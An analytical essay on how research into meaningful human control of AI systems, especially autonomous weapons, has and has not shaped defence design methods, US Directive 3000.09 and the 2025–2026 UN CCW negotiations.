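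On the six levels of uptake, the Dutch guidance has moved from a text to something a supervisor checks, but it hasn't yet been shown to change what inspectors do. The authority requested a plan by 1 December 2025 and said it would publish its assessment and monitor the work. In its response, the Belastingdienst listed three serious concerns the authority had raised, including that human intervention was absent or that the Belastingdienst could not yet show it was meaningful. If the Belastingdienst now records how often inspectors set a selection aside, and why, researchers could compare the figures from before and after any change in training or workload. Those comparisons would be better evidence than another count of how many tools have a person involved.

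## Getting the research into military design and policy

Defence is probably the field where it is hardest to find out whether anyone applies the research on human control, even though the debate began with weapons. Data protection authorities can question a tax office about its software and publish the answers, but no outside body has that power over an army's weapons.

The term "meaningful human control" adds to the difficulty because it entered diplomacy without a definition. Governments' differences became clear when they tried to draft rules. At a meeting in September 2026, according to the unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its "specific forms and methods". Austria warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". A researcher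 who proposes one test of human control for all armed forces takes a side in this dispute, even if she doesn't intend to.

Armed forces also have good reasons for secrecy. A hospital can publish how many of an AI system's errors its doctors catch, but an army that published the same figures would show an enemy which errors to provoke. Companies also want to protect their products. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the 2026 report on autonomous weapons should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. Independent researchers therefore have to rely on published doctrine, interviews with officers and laboratory tasks.

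### Early doubts and the answers to them

Horowitz and Scharre complained in 2015 that people used the term "meaningful human control" without agreeing on its meaning. They also worried that people might compare autonomous weapons with an ideal of control that armed forces have never achieved. Bomber crews in the Second World War released unguided bombs over cities with little idea of where each would land. A standard requiring a person to control every weapon up to the moment of impact would rule out those bombs, but also many guided weapons that hit the wrong people less often.

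Scharre had led the Pentagon group that drafted the US policy on autonomy in weapons, so he was not a neutral observer. But he and his co-author did not reject the concept, and proposed three elements for it: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful; and designers, testers and trainers have done what is needed for effective control.

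They also asked whether meaningful human control was a new requirement or only a way of complying with the existing law of war. States still disagree about this. Turkey said in September 2026 that references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard.

Researchers mostly answered by adding detail. In 2016 Heather Roff and Richard Moyes listed requirements that included predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action and some standard of accountability. Calvert describes a consensus on these basics. Researchers may agree on them, but later negotiations showed that states did not.

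Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini came closer to something an engineer could use. In their view, a person has to prevent malfunctions from causing unlawful attacks, be someone whom others can hold accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. They adapted a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

- Level 1: A person selects the target and starts the attack.
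- Level 2: The software suggests targets and a person chooses.
- Level 3: The software selects a target and a person must approve it.
- Level 4: The software selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can stop it.
- Level 5: The software selects and attacks on the basis of the mission's goals, with no further human involvement.

If-then rules assign a level to each use. For example, people must supervise a weapon at level 4 if it only defends against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting.

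A rule like this can exclude some designs, which the looser definitions could not. Its weakness is that the supervisor may have too little time to judge whether to intervene. If a ship detects a missile 9 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second, the crew have 30 seconds. The supervisor may have a button that stops the defence but little chance of knowing when to press it. Her real decision is whether to switch the system on, given what else is in the air. The rule would have to cover that decision too, and somebody would have to define "sufficiently structured".

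### Control before the weapon is launched

Ekelhof's warning about abstract concepts came from studying how armed forces choose and attack targets. In a conventional air strike, other people have made most of the decisions before the pilot takes off. A commander sets the aims. Analysts propose a target and study it, legal advisers examine it, and someone with the authority approves it. Planners choose the weapon and the time of the attack, partly to limit harm to civilians. The crew then fly to the area and release a bomb that steers itself to stored coordinates, perhaps through cloud, so they may never see what they hit.

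If control means what the pilot knows and does at that moment, the pilot has very little of it, even though nobody would call the bomb an autonomous weapon. Ekelhof therefore argued that policy has to recognise how armed forces distribute control. As Calvert summarises her view, people can exercise control without a direct link to the weapon. He finds it striking that Jonathan Kwik's 2022 framework, which connects features of the weapon and its surroundings to the operator, includes no other people.

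Ekelhof's account fits the Delft theory, in which planners can be the ones in control, and it gives designers a more realistic list of people to support. But it doesn't show that distributed control is good enough, because the theory's tracing condition is still not met if each person in the chain knows only one part of the operation.

Distributed control also depends on how long the planners' information stays true. Suppose they check an area and find no civilians, and there is a 5 per cent chance in each following hour that civilians move in unnoticed. For a bomb that lands an hour later, the risk is 5 per cent. For a weapon that searches the area for 12 hours, it is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent, even though the same people gave the same approvals. A designer can reduce this risk by shortening the search, or by having someone keep checking the area who can call the weapon back.

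Another remedy is to restrict the targets. *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank or a warship seldom changes status in this way. The ICRC therefore wants states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, and to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. For an engineer, the limit on objects would work like an operational design domain. Earlier drafts of the UN text contained this limit, but the July 2026 draft did not.

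### Methods from defence institutes

Applied research institutes turn such ideas into procedures and prototypes, but public accounts seldom link these to a weapon. TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications* describes work with the Dutch defence ministry, NATO and universities. It mentions a prototype system for delegating tasks, already in use with people and robots, and a laboratory test that measures the degree of human control. It names no military unit that uses either and no weapon to which either has been applied.

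TNO's researchers also develop "team design patterns", standard descriptions of how people and machines divide a task, when work passes from one to the other, and what information each needs. An engineer can compare patterns before writing any software. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), Jasper van der Waa and colleagues tried three patterns that gave the machine different degrees of autonomy. Healthcare professionals used them in a simulation of medical triage with too few resources to treat every patient according to the guidelines.

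The participants felt in control of the team's moral choices when they saw the consequences soon afterwards. When the consequences came much later, they felt less control and less responsibility. They made little use of the machine's explanations during the task, though they later called them useful. Findings from doctors in a simulation may not apply to officers in a war. Still, the effect of delay is a concern for distributed control, because a planner may approve a target long before the attack and never learn what happened. Designers could have the system report the results of each attack to the people who planned it.

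NATO's Science and Technology Organization, which coordinates defence research among member states, has run a workshop and a research group on human control of AI-based systems. The workshop used scenarios so that specialists from different countries could compare ideas without revealing their own equipment. The specialists themselves were therefore the users, and they did not test their ideas on a fielded system. Such groups can spread a method among people who advise defence ministries, but they can't require a ministry to use it.

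Australia's defence science organisation went further towards procurement. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which Kate Devitt and colleagues published in 2021 after a large workshop with defence, industry and academic participants, asks who is responsible for the AI, how people control it, how they can trust it, whether its use is lawful, and how it records its actions. It offers three tools:

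- A checklist on matters such as the military context, the decisions the AI supports and how it works with its operators.
- A risk matrix, in which a project team lists each ethical risk, what it will do about it and who is responsible.
- A Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan for riskier projects, in which the supplier sets out how it will meet legal and ethical requirements.

The plan is the most useful of these for getting research into a product, because a ministry can write it into a contract. The supplier then has to deliver it with the software, and no treaty or standard is needed. A ministry could also require the plan to include results from an experiment with real operators.

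The method was not official policy when it appeared. In 2021, Dianna Gaetjens and colleagues applied it to a tactical command-and-control system that would help an operator direct several uncrewed vehicles. The system was only envisioned, so the case study tested whether the questions were useful but not whether asking them changed what soldiers did.

### The American directive

The most influential national policy, US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, refers to human judgment rather than meaningful human control. The directive, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions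 of the same weapon. It added that this judgment does not require manual control of the weapon.

The directive gives engineers more guidance than that phrase alone. Developers have to test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and make its controls understandable to trained operators. Senior officials have to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Some uses are exempt, including defending a ship or base against a sudden attack with a weapon that people supervise.

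This process requirement could expose a badly designed screen, but it sets no minimum for how much a person must know or how long she must have to decide. *Rules about LAWS*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, reports that the Trump administration announced in March 2026 that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. That is consistent with the directive, which sets out how officials approve such weapons and does not ban them.

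### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

States negotiate over these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, led the drafting from 2024, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group met formally for 30 days over three years.

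By 2025 the central phrase in the talks was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It combined the campaigners' term, "control", with the Americans' term, "judgement", and "context-appropriate" left states the same freedom as "appropriate" does in the directive. States were still debating what the phrase meant that September, according to *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation that follows the talks.

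The July 2026 draft was more detailed. According to the ICRC, paragraph 36 required human judgement and control and listed four measures for putting them into practice. Paragraph 39 required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which covers part of Roff and Moyes's list. The ICRC urged states to preserve both paragraphs.

The experts adopted a weaker report on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The final text affirms that human control and judgment are necessary for complying with the law, but it no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. For researchers who want to influence products, the missing references to design and development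 may matter most, because operators can do little about choices engineers made years earlier.

In the transcripts, the chair and Turkey refer to "control and human judgment". If that is the adopted wording, "human" no longer modifies "control". A state could then argue that software may exercise control as long as a person has exercised judgment at some point. Human Rights Watch evidently reads the text as requiring human control, so the ambiguity may come up again.

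The other change was to require that a weapon "can be understood". The chair explained on 3 September that he made it because a text could hardly ensure that people understand a weapon (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, also an unofficial transcript). He has a point, but the people using such a weapon may still not understand it, so the new wording falls short of the tracing condition.

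The report's description of the weapons creates a further problem for tracing. Earlier drafts covered weapons and components that were "functionally integrated". The final version covers any combination "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. In EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that in a network, the sensor that finds a target and the device that confirms it may change with the circumstances. It may then be impossible to say in advance what the weapon system consists of. A ministry that wanted to name the person who understood the whole system would first have to decide which components belonged to it.

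### The review conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Before the meeting, 76 states supported negotiations on a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were among the convention's 128 members, a majority of about 55 per cent. That was not enough, because the convention works by consensus, which lets any member block a decision.

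The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

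The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" because the path to a binding text remains open. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity. Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, quotes a campaigner who called it "pushing the can down the road". Both views are defensible. The task to "elaborate" goes further than discussing possible elements, but the states that removed the technical requirements in September can block them again.

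### Where the words came from

The American wording did not come from research on meaningful human control, since the directive dates from 2012, before Article 36 had brought the term into use and years before the Delft philosophers published their theory. In the UN text, "control" comes more from campaigners than from this research, and "judgment" more from the United States. Engineers and military lawyers use "predictable" and "reliable" so often that finding these words in a draft does not prove that anyone had read Roff and Moyes.

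Researchers had a better chance of influencing the interpretation. The chair thanked academics, among others, for their expertise, and the group's mandate called for legal, military and technological advice. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows how such advice can reach the group. The chair submitted a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland and other states submitted one on the "human element". In the clearest case of technical work entering the talks through a state, Brazil proposed uses for a standard from IEEE, the engineers' association, on ethically driven robots.

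Campaigners also connect the drafts with meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed measures to give users a functional understanding of the weapons, and called this understanding a key component of meaningful human control. The statement is evidence of how campaigners read the draft, but not of the drafters' reasons for writing it.

The Netherlands chaired the talks and is home to Delft and TNO, so some influence is plausible, but the public record doesn't establish it. The most relevant discussion, of paragraphs 34 to 37, including the role of the human, is missing from that record because the chair moved it to an informal meeting on the evening of 3 September. An outsider can compare the drafts from before and after the meeting but can't tell whose argument changed the wording. On the available evidence, research may have contributed to the interpretation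 and supplied little of the wording, and neither tracking nor tracing is recognisable as a requirement in what states adopted.

People who moved from research into government had a more visible effect. Horowitz, a political scientist, later directed the Pentagon office that oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive. A research centre can't easily plan for a move like that, or for a membership like van den Hoven's in a European advisory group. A centre without such a member could help a friendly government write a working paper for the new expert group. "Can be understood" would be a good subject, because the experts have yet to settle who must be able to understand a weapon, how much they must understand, and how a state could test that understanding without revealing how the weapon works.
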